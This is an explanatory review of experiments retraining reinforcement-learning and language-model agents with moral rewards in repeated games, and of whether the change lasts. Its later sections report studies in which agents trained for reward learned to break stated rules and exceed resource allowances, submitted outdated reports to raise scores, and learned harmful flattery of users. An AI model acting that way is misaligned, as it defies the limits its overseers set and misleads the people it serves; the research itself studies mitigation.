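# Retraining exploitative reinforcement-learning agents with moral rewards: does the change last?

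## Repeated games, moral rewards and what counts as durable change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving it numerical rewards for the results of its actions. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have used it to train programs, called agents, to play games of cooperation and betrayal over many rounds. These agents often learn to exploit partners who cooperate. One proposed remedy is to keep the game the same, add a reward term that scores the agent's conduct or its effect on others, and train the agent again. Few experiments have directly tested how far the improvement extends or how long it lasts, and both questions remain open.

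In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) ran one such retraining on Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. For the first 500 training episodes, the agent was rewarded with the game's points, and it learned to defect (betray the other player). For the next 500, a moral reward replaced the points, and the agent cooperated more. They report that it had unlearned the selfish strategy "to some extent".

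Someone who watches the last of those episodes can conclude that the agent's moves have changed in this game, against this partner, while this reward is in force. That change does not show that the agent would also cooperate in a different game, that it would keep cooperating once the moral reward stopped, or that the network no longer contains the old way of playing. Knowing how the game and the training work helps explain why.

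### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same moment and without talking. The payoffs below apply throughout, with the agent's points first and the partner's second.

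| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. It earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) call the motive for defecting against a cooperator greed and the motive for defecting against a defector fear. Two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is still the single-round game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

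In a repeated game, a move can affect later rounds because the partner can respond to it. In theory, a known last round removes this reason to cooperate. Both players defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Their moves in the round before then can't change what happens in the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The forum post *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* notes that this holds for any game with an upper limit on its length. With no known end, cooperation can be stable. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) tested which of the sixteen deterministic strategies that look back one round are a best reply to a copy of themselves after every possible history. Three passed: always defecting; "grim", which cooperates only while both players have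 done so; and "Pavlov", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. Pavlov earned by far the most.

The most famous strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. According to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, it was the simplest program in his first computer tournament and won, then won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), he and the biologist William Hamilton argued that such reciprocity can take hold among selfish players and persist once established. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), who built agents on the same pattern for more complicated games, describe tit-for-tat as nice (it starts by cooperating), provokable (it is meant to avoid being exploited) and forgiving (it lets a partner make amends).

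A selfish agent can earn 4 points every round by defecting against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, but against tit-for-tat it earns 4 points only once before its partner retaliates. The best response, meaning the strategy that earns an agent the most against a given partner, therefore depends on how the partner plays, and an agent that cooperates may be doing so only for the points.

### How an agent learns to play

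At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then gets a reward and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. In most experiments on these games, the state is just the pair of moves from the previous round, so there are only four states and a policy only has to specify what the agent does in each.

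In training, the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 making later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a point in the next round counts as 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that as 0.81. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for ever is then worth 30 points, while defecting for ever is worth 13. Babes and colleagues give steady cooperation as the best response to tit-for-tat at this discount factor, and steady defection as the best response to an unconditional cooperator.

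Simple agents can find this out for themselves. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the long-run reward that follows. After every move the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the resulting state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It learns only from the moves it makes. Once the estimate for defection falls below the one for cooperation, the agent defects only in its random moves, so it updates its estimate for defection only on those moves.

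Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisonerʹs Dilemma*, found that all their Q-learners came to play optimally against tit-for-tat. The Q-learners had far more trouble against another learner, because a partner that is also adapting keeps changing the environment. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, observe that even in the simplest dilemmas, ordinary reinforcement learning typically settles on outcomes that leave players worse off than they need be. So a selfish reward does not always produce an exploiter, but it does so often enough to be a problem. The Gemma agent learned from its game reward to defect against tit-for-tat, where a sufficiently far-sighted agent would have cooperated.

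A language model needs little more than a prompt to play the game. Tennant and colleagues gave theirs the payoff table, each player's last move and two choices labelled "action1" and "action2". They left out the words "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" so that the model could not rely on descriptions of the game in its training data. The model's answer counts as its move, and any answer other than the two labels brings a 6-point penalty.

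Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, then adjusts the network's weights. Policy-gradient methods do this by making answers that earned more than expected more probable. Language models are usually trained with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which keeps each update small. It is combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities, so that the model keeps its command of language as its rewards rise. To save computation, Tennant and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added beside the original weights. The original weights stay fixed, and the matrices have about 5 per cent as many parameters as the model. Because the drift penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, there is reason not to expect a short retraining to change it very much.

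A model can also learn from worked examples instead of its own moves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o this way for a version of the dilemma where one player moves first. The training data are the moves that a purely self-interested player or a morally motivated one would choose, computed from an economic formula for each type of player. A model trained on the moral player's moves imitates that player without receiving a moral reward.

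### Rewards for conduct

A moral reward is a number computed from a formula the designers wrote, and it is either added to the game's own points or replaces them. One common version penalizes the agent for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated (a deontological reward, after the ethics of duty). Another gives it the sum of both players' points (a utilitarian reward). *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses "extrinsic" for the game's payoff and "intrinsic" for a reward based on the agent's own principles. "Intrinsic" is a slightly too strong word, because the training code computes the reward, and we still need to find out whether the network learns anything that deserves to be called a principle. The prompt in the Gemma experiment asks for the highest possible score in points and does not mention the moral reward.

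The idea is older than language-model agents. Babes and colleagues gave Q-learners an extra "social" reward in 2008 to steer them towards mutual cooperation early in learning, with self-interest still the final aim. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, went further and changed what the agent was after. Their prosocial agent receives

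U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

where α now stands for the weight on the partner. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at 0.5 it counts both players equally. With equal weights and the payoffs in the table above, cooperation is worth 3 against a cooperator where defection is worth 2, and 2 against a defector where defection is worth 1. The dilemma has disappeared. An agent that maximises this reward will cooperate for the same reason that it defected before, which is why cooperation during moral training is such weak evidence of anything deeper.

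Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their agents in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting together but either can play safe by foraging alone. They proved that making even one of the two players prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so they only need help reaching it. If the prosocial reward were then removed, the payoffs alone would give them no reason to stop. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is not an equilibrium for selfish players, so removing the reward would give them a reason to defect.

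Other researchers rewarded agents for avoiding unequal payoffs, or for a preferred balance between their own gains and other people's. In *Modeling Moral Choices*, Tennant and colleagues based their rewards on moral philosophy and compared several. They tested every pairing of five kinds of moral Q-learner and one selfish one, for 10,000 rounds each, in the prisoner's dilemma and two related games. Their version of the dilemma gives 1 to a betrayed cooperator and 2 each for mutual defection, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the ones here. According to their summary in *Hybrid Approaches*, every moral type learned to cooperate fully given enough exploration, but the agent rewarded for equality learned least efficiently. This is unsurprising, because the equality reward is the same for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation.

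Those agents received their moral reward from the first round. The 2024 work on Gemma applied the method to language models and, in some runs, introduced the moral reward only after the model had learned to play selfishly, so those runs test retraining. Success has a drawback in either case. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but could make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

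### Changed, transferred, persistent, gone

The statement that an agent "now cooperates" can mean four things: its behaviour has changed; the change transfers to situations outside the retraining; the change persists when the moral reward ends or the agent is trained towards another goal; or the old strategy is gone from the network. Each of these claims needs its own test.

A change in behaviour can be real and still depend on details of the training. The fine-tuned Gemma models kept their pattern of play when Tennant and colleagues gave them a new pair of labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the behaviour changed, and they concluded that the model could not reason about the two labels in reverse. Part of what it had learned was tied to particular words, and a test with only the original labels would have shown cooperation without revealing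 this.

Transfer does not guarantee persistence. Tests of transfer usually examine a finished model, which cannot revert because its weights no longer change. Even if an agent cooperates in every game its designers can think of, it may stop once it resumes learning for its own points. With a partner who always cooperates, each random defection earns 4 points where cooperation earns 3, so a Q-learner will drift back to defection. Something similar happened to the agents of Babes and colleagues. Against another learner, the social reward made good results more reliable, raising the agent's score at the lower quartile of 1,000 runs from about 1.5 to 2.25 points a round. Against an unconditional cooperator, the same agents averaged 3.97, about as much as occasional random moves allow, so they were defecting nearly all the time. Babes and colleagues counted this as a success, since they had designed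 the extra reward to speed up learning without changing the behaviour finally learned. For lasting cooperation, however, the result suggests that early moral rewards may have little effect once learning continues without them.

Persistence also doesn't show that the old strategy has gone. An agent may keep cooperating after the moral reward stops because its partner plays tit-for-tat and the losses from retaliation would outweigh the gain from defecting. It may defect again when paired with a partner that never retaliates. Tennant and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean giving some principles priority over others in the agent's decisions, which they distinguish from removing knowledge from a model. *Hybrid Approaches* also cites other researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning may put only a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unaltered model, and that further training could easily undo it.

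An agent can return to defection without having kept its old strategy. The Q-learner stores all it has learned about the game in eight numbers, one for each of two actions in four states. Setting all eight to zero would erase the exploitative strategy, but the agent would still learn to defect against an unconditional cooperator once points were again its only reward. A better test of whether the old strategy survived is to compare how quickly the retrained agent returns to defection with how quickly another agent learns to defect for the first time.

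## Retraining an agent that has learned to defect

A moral reward can undo a habit of defecting only if it makes cooperation earn more than defection, and the situations in which this happens depend on the reward. Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma on four rewards. All four penalize answers other than the two permitted labels, but their formulas otherwise differ, as does the move that earns more in a single round.

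| Reward | What the agent receives | Better move if the partner has just cooperated | Better move if the partner has just defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Cooperate, by 3 | No difference |
| Utilitarian | Its own points plus the partner's | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
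| Game plus deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 |

The penalty depends on the partner's previous move, while the points depend on its current one. Suppose the agent receives the combined reward and its partner has just cooperated. If the partner cooperates again, defecting earns 4 − 3 = 1 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner now defects, defecting earns 1 − 3 = −2 and cooperating earns 0. Cooperating is better by 2 in both cases. If the partner has just defected, the penalty doesn't apply, and defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, as usual. The utilitarian reward is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when only one player cooperates and 2 for mutual defection, so cooperating adds 2 whatever the partner does.

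An agent that followed the combined reward round by round would play tit-for-tat, cooperating after its partner cooperates and defecting after its partner defects. Two tit-for-tat players who start from a random pair of previous moves either cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns defecting, and on average half their moves are cooperative. Gemma's behavior was consistent with this when it was trained from the start on the combined reward against a tit-for-tat partner. It cooperated and defected about equally often across five runs and avoided defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

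The pure deontological reward had a less predictable effect. It is the same for both moves after a partner defects, yet the model trained on it came to prefer cooperation in general. A likely reason is that the cooperative label was never penalized, so the model lost no reward by always choosing it.

These comparisons ignore a move's effect on later rounds, which is probably the right simplification for Gemma. PPO for language models commonly treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, so an answer gets credit only for the reward that directly follows it. An agent trained this way would defect against tit-for-tat, as Gemma did, because retaliation lowers the rewards only for later answers.

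### The switch at episode 500

Every run lasted 1,000 episodes. Each episode began with a random pair of previous moves in the prompt. The model then played five rounds against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, or three against a second language model that was learning at the same time. Each round's moves went into the next prompt. PPO updated the model after each episode.

At episode 500 of the retraining runs, Tennant and colleagues replaced the game's points with either the deontological or the utilitarian reward. They did not try the combined reward here. From then on, the moral reward was applied to 2,500 moves against tit-for-tat, or 1,500 against the second model. The published results are averages over five random seeds, which set the chance events in a run. They exclude runs in which the model never produced a permitted label, which happened in one in six of the early runs.

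A control model trained on the game reward for all 1,000 episodes ended up defecting nearly 100 per cent of the time, which shows that defection does not fade with more training alone. However, the retrained models had trained on the game reward for only half as long, so their tendency to defect may have been less firmly established.

After the switch, the models cooperated more under both moral rewards and with both kinds of partner. The unlearning was only partial, because they did not reach the levels of cooperation seen in models trained on a moral reward throughout. Of those comparison models, the deontological one almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian one reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. (In later tests with the weights fixed, the retrained models and the comparison models played similarly.)

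The switch to the utilitarian reward was also unstable, and the moral reward obtained varied widely between runs. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian strategy is slower to learn in any case, so the behavior of a model retrained from selfish play fluctuates before it stabilizes. The reward formula may also contribute, because a utilitarian reward of 4 can mean either that the agent cooperated with a defector or that it defected against a cooperator. Until the training procedure has learned to account for the partner's move, the same reward reinforces both actions. The deontological reward avoids this ambiguity because its penalty depends on the agent's own move and a fact already in the prompt.

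Tennant and colleagues attribute the shortfall in cooperation to the shorter moral phase, which was half as long as in the comparison runs. They may be right, but the design can't separate the effect of less moral training from the effect of having learned to defect first. A fairer comparison would use a fresh model after 500 episodes of moral reward. Even then, the retrained model would have an advantage, because it has already had 500 episodes to learn the answer format. A fresh model has to learn the format as well as the strategy, since Gemma without fine-tuning fails to produce the permitted labels in response to this kind of prompt.

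The runs also ended with the moral reward still in place, so they do not show whether the cooperation would have lasted if the game reward had returned.

The later paper *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cooperated after training on the utilitarian reward, the sum of the players' rewards. Those agents had not first been trained to be selfish, so the result adds to the evidence that the reward can teach cooperation but doesn't show whether it can retrain an agent that has learned to defect.

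### Why a settled defector is hard to retrain

An agent that learns from its own moves can reinforce cooperation only when it cooperates, and a settled defector hardly ever does. The simplest possible policy shows how much this matters. Suppose a single adjustable number determines the probability p that the agent cooperates, and cooperation is better than defection by an amount Δ. The average push towards cooperation from a policy-gradient update is then proportional to

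p (1 − p) Δ

With the utilitarian reward, Δ is 2. An agent that cooperates in half of its moves gets a push of 0.5, while one that cooperates in 1 per cent of them gets a push of about 0.02, which is 25 times weaker for the same reward. About 95 per cent of the time, a batch of five moves from the second agent contains no cooperation. Penalising its defections does not solve the problem, because if it defects and loses points in every round, the batch contains no example of a better move.

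The deontological reward adds another difficulty because it distinguishes between cooperating and defecting only when the partner has just cooperated, and partners that retaliate seldom cooperate with a constant defector. Against tit-for-tat, the random starting moves mean that the partner may have just cooperated in either of the first two rounds of an episode. From the third round on, the partner has always just defected, and both moves earn 0. If the starting moves are equally likely, the agent is penalized in one round out of five on average. Against a second model that also always defects, it is penalized in one round out of six. Without the random starts, it would hardly ever be penalized.

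The switch to the utilitarian reward was the unstable one, even though that reward distinguishes between the moves in every round. The difficulty of retraining evidently depends on more than how often the reward carries information.

Training on worked examples, as in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, avoids the problem of untried moves because the model does not have to find the moral player's moves by chance. However, that experiment did not start with a model trained to defect, so it does not show how well examples would overcome an exploitative strategy.

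More direct evidence that a model's starting habits limit what it learns from reward comes from language models that give advice, although it concerns safety-trained models learning harmful behaviour rather than the reverse. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rewarded 11 instruction-trained models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for pleasing simulated users, half of whom wanted harmful encouragement or political flattery. The training was on-policy, so each model learned only from answers it had just produced. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which here collected five answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. An answer that the model never gives can't be reinforced this way, so Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model's existing safety training as an "exploration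 filter".

To test this, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had only learned to predict text, in an environment where the model plays a therapist. Both learned harmful encouragement about as strongly as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size learned little or none. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the protection came from safety training, not size. Chat models differ from base models in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training, but it does show that size alone gave no protection.

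By the same reasoning, selfish training could keep a moral reward from changing a defector. This is an inference, since the study did not retrain any defectors. The filter depends on which answers a model tends to produce, so it should work the same way whether those answers are kind or exploitative. It may be much weaker in Gemma, though, because 500 selfish episodes are very little training compared with what a commercial chat model receives.

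The filter can also fail partway through training. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters looked as safe as the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions at the start. Its harmful exploitation did not rise in the first half of training, but then rose sharply and exceeded that of the two smallest models in its family. A defector that seems not to respond to a moral reward might likewise change late and quickly, and a retraining run that stops early would miss the change.

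The effect of model size on this protection also depends on the environment. Larger models were less prone to harmful exploitation in the therapist environment (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more prone to it in a general advice environment (+0.81) and in political conversation (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference between the first two environments partly to the therapist role and partly to whether the model could detect a willing victim from the user's writing style. They also argue that training on answers from another source would bypass the filter. They trained only with GRPO, so this claim rests on the contrast between their results and other researchers'.

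### Retraining agents that break rules for profit

A second retraining experiment used office-like tasks instead of games. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B to carry out tasks with software tools under stated rules. In the API task, the agent completes computing jobs on its own machine or by sending requests to an outside service, for which it has a fixed allowance. In the Allocation task, it distributes a limited resource over several periods. The Workshop task is the Allocation task with different objects, documents and tools. In all three, the agent can exceed its allowance, and it produces more real work when it does.

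Shen built each task so that the agent can reach the basic goal within the rules, but at least one way of breaking them earns more than any way of keeping them. The higher reward for breaking the rules resembles the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, although here no other player loses points and the harm is that the agent does something it isn't permitted to do. Shen confirmed that each task met both conditions by running a rule-abiding example and a rule-breaking example through the same tools the agent uses, and by computing the most that a rule-abiding run could earn, or an upper limit on it.

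Training on the task reward alone taught the model to break the rules, even though the prompts stated them throughout. In nine API cases, the original model committed no violations in 36 attempts. After training, it committed a violation in 32 of 36.

The remedy was a penalty on top of the task reward:

reward = task reward − λ × violation

Here "violation" is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the attempt and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, which Shen set at 1. Keeping the rules becomes the best policy when λ exceeds the extra reward the agent can get by breaking them. The combined reward in the Gemma experiment meets a similar condition, because its 3-point penalty exceeds the 1 point the agent gains by defecting.

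Shen's penalty is cruder in one respect than Gemma's, which applied to every defection against a cooperator. An agent in Shen's tasks loses the same amount for one violation as for ten, so after the first violation the penalty gives it no reason to stop.

Shen took one model that had already learned to violate the rules and continued its training in two ways. One branch kept the task reward and the other added the penalty. Shen then tested both branches on 12 cases of each task, with four attempts per case. The violation figures come from attempts with a restricted allowance, and the work scores come from attempts with full authorisation, which allowed the model to use more of the resource.

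| Task | Violations, task reward only | Violations, penalty added | Authorised work, task reward only | Authorised work, penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 43 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 0.661 | 0.767 |
| API | 44 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Workshop | 46 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 0.678 | 0.734 |

The penalty cut violations by about a quarter relative to the other branch. The retrained agent still broke a rule in 65 to 73 per cent of its attempts, so Shen's description of the result as partial mitigation is fair. Shen also found fewer profitable violations, meaning those that earned more than any rule-abiding run could.

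The second branch from the same parent is a strength of the design because it separates the effect of the penalty from that of further training. But each branch was a single trained model, so the 48 attempts reflect variation between cases and between attempts, but not how much the result would change if Shen repeated the training. As with Gemma, no later phase tested how the agent behaved once the penalty was removed.

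The penalty worked much better when it was applied from the start of training. In a separate comparison on API tasks, the original model violated the rules in 13 of 48 attempts, a model trained on the task reward in 36, and a model trained with the penalty from the start in 4. The retrained agent had violated them far more often, in 34 of 48. The two experiments used different sets of cases and different training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction agrees with the Gemma results, in which models trained only on moral rewards cooperated more than retrained ones.

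The size of the penalty probably doesn't explain why so many violations remained. In a billing task that Shen analysed separately, the best rule-abiding run earned 0.87 and a rule-breaking run earned 0.91. A penalty of 1 is far larger than that difference of 0.04.

A better explanation is that GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, each loses 1 point and so does the average, so the penalty cancels out. The API model that stayed on the task reward followed the rules in only 4 of 48 attempts. At that rate, about half of all groups of eight attempts, the size Shen used in another run, would contain no rule-abiding attempt. The share would be higher still if the agent broke the rules more often in some cases than in others. Shen did not measure this, but a large penalty can have a weak effect in this way on an agent that already breaks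 the rules almost every time.

### New tasks and the cost to useful work

Shen's most striking results on new kinds of task come from models that received the penalty from the start. In one test, the agent had to publish a piece of work with a current test report and approval while the owner changed the requirements. None of the models had trained on such tasks. The model trained on resource tasks with the penalty finished without a violation in 57 of 64 attempts (89.1 per cent), compared with 34 (53.1 per cent) for the model trained on the task reward alone and 43 (67.2 per cent) for the original model. Of the 36-point difference between the two trained models, about 22 points are an improvement on the original model, and the rest is harm done by training on the task reward alone.

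The advantage shrank on a harder version in which requirements changed and the owner withdrew permissions and later restored them. The model trained with the penalty succeeded in 36 of 64 attempts, compared with 29 for the model trained on the task reward and 27 for the original model.

Shen trained another pair of models only on Validation, a repair task in which an agent can raise its score by submitting an outdated report, and then tested them on new Allocation cases. The model trained with the penalty committed profitable violations in 17 of 62 attempts, compared with 28 for the model trained without it and 20 for the original model. Counting violations of every kind, it did no better than the original model, with 39 each. Here the penalty mainly kept the task reward from making the model worse.

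None of these tests used the retrained violator. The closest to a transfer test for that agent is the Workshop row of the table, where the surroundings are new but the underlying problem is the same as in Allocation. The penalty reduced violations about as much in Workshop as in Allocation, which suggests that the improvement did not depend on the original names and tools. The result does not show whether a retrained violator would also behave better under a different kind of rule.

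Compliance barely reduced the retrained agent's useful work under full authorisation. Its score was almost unchanged on API and higher on the other two tasks. This suggests that the agent did not reduce its violations by using less of the resource in every situation, which should have reduced its authorised work too.

The model trained with the penalty from the start scored lower for work than the model trained on the task reward, especially under the restricted allowance. On API tasks with full authorisation, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.999 for the task-reward model and 0.834 for the original model. Under the restricted allowance, it scored 0.689, compared with 0.908 for the task-reward model, which exceeded its allowance in many of its attempts. In one case, when the allowance grew, the penalty-trained model increased its outside requests from 9 to 17 and its work score from 0.708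 to 1.000 without a violation.

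## What happens when the moral reward stops

Ending a moral reward has no effect on an agent whose weights no longer change. Tennant and colleagues tested their retrained Gemma models with the weights frozen in this way.

An agent that keeps learning is less likely to stay cooperative. Once the game's points are its only reward, its updates favour whatever earns more points, so in the long run it should keep cooperating only where cooperation is a best response. The Gemma runs did not test this, but the payoffs allow a precise prediction, and experiments with simpler learners test parts of it.

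### When cooperation pays for itself

Under the standard payoffs, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round, and one that always defects earns 4 points once and 1 point in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, steady cooperation is worth at least as much as steady defection when

3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so cooperation pays when γ is at least 1/3.

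An agent might also try alternating. It defects, cooperates while its partner retaliates, and defects again once the partner returns to cooperation. This earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, which is worth 4 / (1 − γ²). Steady cooperation also matches or beats this when γ is at least 1/3, and below 1/3 steady defection beats both. No other plans need checking, because tit-for-tat depends only on the agent's previous move. The agent therefore faces just two situations, one where the partner is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect.

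The threshold is the same in both comparisons because defecting always gains the agent 1 point now and loses it 3 points in the next round, when the partner defects instead of cooperating. An agent in mutual defection can likewise give up 1 point now to gain 3 in the next round. A sufficiently patient agent therefore has a reason both to keep cooperating and to resume cooperating after a lapse.

If the partner punishes only half of all defections, the expected loss falls to 1.5 points and the threshold rises to 2/3. If the partner never punishes, steady defection is worth 4 / (1 − γ) and steady cooperation 3 / (1 − γ), so defection is worth more at every discount factor. This is also true against a partner who moves at random, because the agent's actions don't affect the partner's next move.

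### How far ahead Gemma's training looked

Trained on the game reward, Gemma learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which is a mistake for any agent with a discount factor above 1/3. Short episodes don't explain this, because even over five rounds with a partner that starts by cooperating, an agent that cooperates four times and then defects collects 16 points, while one that always defects collects 8. If the random starting moves make the partner open with a defection, the best possible total is 13, and always defecting earns 5.

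A better explanation for the defection is that training credited each answer only with its own reward, which in effect sets the discount factor between rounds to zero. This is an inference from the software library that Tennant and colleagues used, *TRL*, by von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020). In the library's introductory example, a PPO update takes a prompt, an answer and one reward for that answer. Tennant and colleagues describe the rounds of an episode as a batch, which fits this pattern.

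It also predicts that Gemma would have gone back to defecting, even against tit-for-tat, if the game reward had returned after the moral phase with the same training method. Tennant and colleagues did not run that experiment. With the same model, partner and payoffs, a method that credited each move with points from later rounds could have produced lasting cooperation.

### Switching the payments off

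Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran the closest experiment to ending a moral reward. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, they rewarded two learners for cooperating and then removed the reward. Each learner had no memory of earlier rounds and cooperated with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ), where θ was its only parameter.

A third program, the planner, observed both moves and could add up to 3 points to each learner's reward or take up to 3 away. Its aim was the highest possible total of game points for the two learners, minus a small charge for the payments. Since the planner could not choose their moves, it had to influence how they learned. It did so by looking one update ahead:

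V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₁ · ∂V/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V/∂θ₂

Here V is the expected total of game points, and Δθ₁ and Δθ₂ are the changes the learners are about to make. Those changes depend on the payments, so the planner adjusted the payments in the direction that increased the right-hand side.

Both learners began by cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 episodes the planner stopped, and the learners continued for another 4,000 with only the game's points as reward. Baumann and colleagues ran this experiment ten times in each of three games. The percentages below are the average probability that both players cooperate.

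| Game | Points for mutual cooperation, being betrayed, betraying, mutual defection | Never paid | After 4,000 paid episodes | After 4,000 more without payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3, 2, 3.5, 1 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, which had the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation all but vanished. But the two learners' combined score averaged 2.60 points a round, so about 15 per cent of all moves were still cooperative. If both learners had cooperated equally often, mutual cooperation would have been above 2 per cent. So in at least some runs, one learner must have kept cooperating well after its partner had gone back to defecting, and scored lower as a result.

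The planner's rewards and penalties had shrunk long before it stopped intervening. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing defection took less intervention because there was hardly any defection left to punish. By the end, cooperation depended on a penalty that the learners almost never received. A deontological penalty added to the game's points works the same way, since an agent that obeys the rule earns exactly what it would earn without the penalty. Its recent rewards therefore don't show whether it would keep cooperating if the penalty were removed. Removing the penalty changes the agent's rewards only when it defects.

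In Chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner defects does better to cooperate, and the stable outcomes have one defector and one cooperator. The scores fit this pattern, since one player was exploiting the other in nearly all the rounds without mutual cooperation, and both defected only about 1 per cent of the time. The mutual cooperation rate of 53.8 per cent varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points. It was probably still falling, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and the half-point gain from defecting against a cooperator reduces it slowly.

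These were outside payments to learners with one adjustable number each, not moral rewards for a language model. A payment adds to the learner's reward just as a moral reward would, so the direction of the result should carry over, but its speed may not. The learners also lacked the memory needed to retaliate. Retaliation can make mutual cooperation stable, as Baumann notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), so the collapse in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't contradict the prediction that a patient agent would keep cooperating with tit-for-tat.

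### Why cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, a player's best move depends on how likely the partner is to hunt. With the payoffs in the table, where hunting counts as cooperation, a player who thinks the partner will hunt with probability p expects 3p from hunting and 2p + (1 − p) from foraging. Hunting is better when p is above 50 per cent. Two learners who each start by hunting 25 per cent of the time are below that threshold, so each learns to forage in response to the other. The payments raised both above it, and after the payments stopped, the game's own points were enough to keep them hunting.

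A prosocial reward has the same effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer analysed players who choose the best move given what they believe their partner will do, then update that belief after seeing the partner's move. If one player weighs the partner's points equally with its own, hunting alone is worth 1 to it, the average of its own 0 and the partner's 2. Foraging is also worth 1, whatever the partner does. Hunting is therefore never worse than foraging, even for a player who is almost sure that the partner will forage. Seeing this player hunt makes the partner expect it to hunt again. Once each player believes the other will hunt with a probability above 1/2, neither needs the prosocial reward to keep hunting.

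Coordination is harder to reach in larger or more complicated games. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five players on a network where one central player was connected to each of the others. Making only that player prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt. When every player was connected to every other, one prosocial player had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort among five players determines everyone's payoff, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial. A single prosocial player also helped little in a version played on a grid, where the stag chases the nearest player. That player tends to bump into the stag before its partner arrives, and so learns to avoid it.

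Peysakhovich and Lerer kept the prosocial reward on throughout, so the direct evidence that hunting can continue after a temporary reward ends comes from the switch-off experiment.

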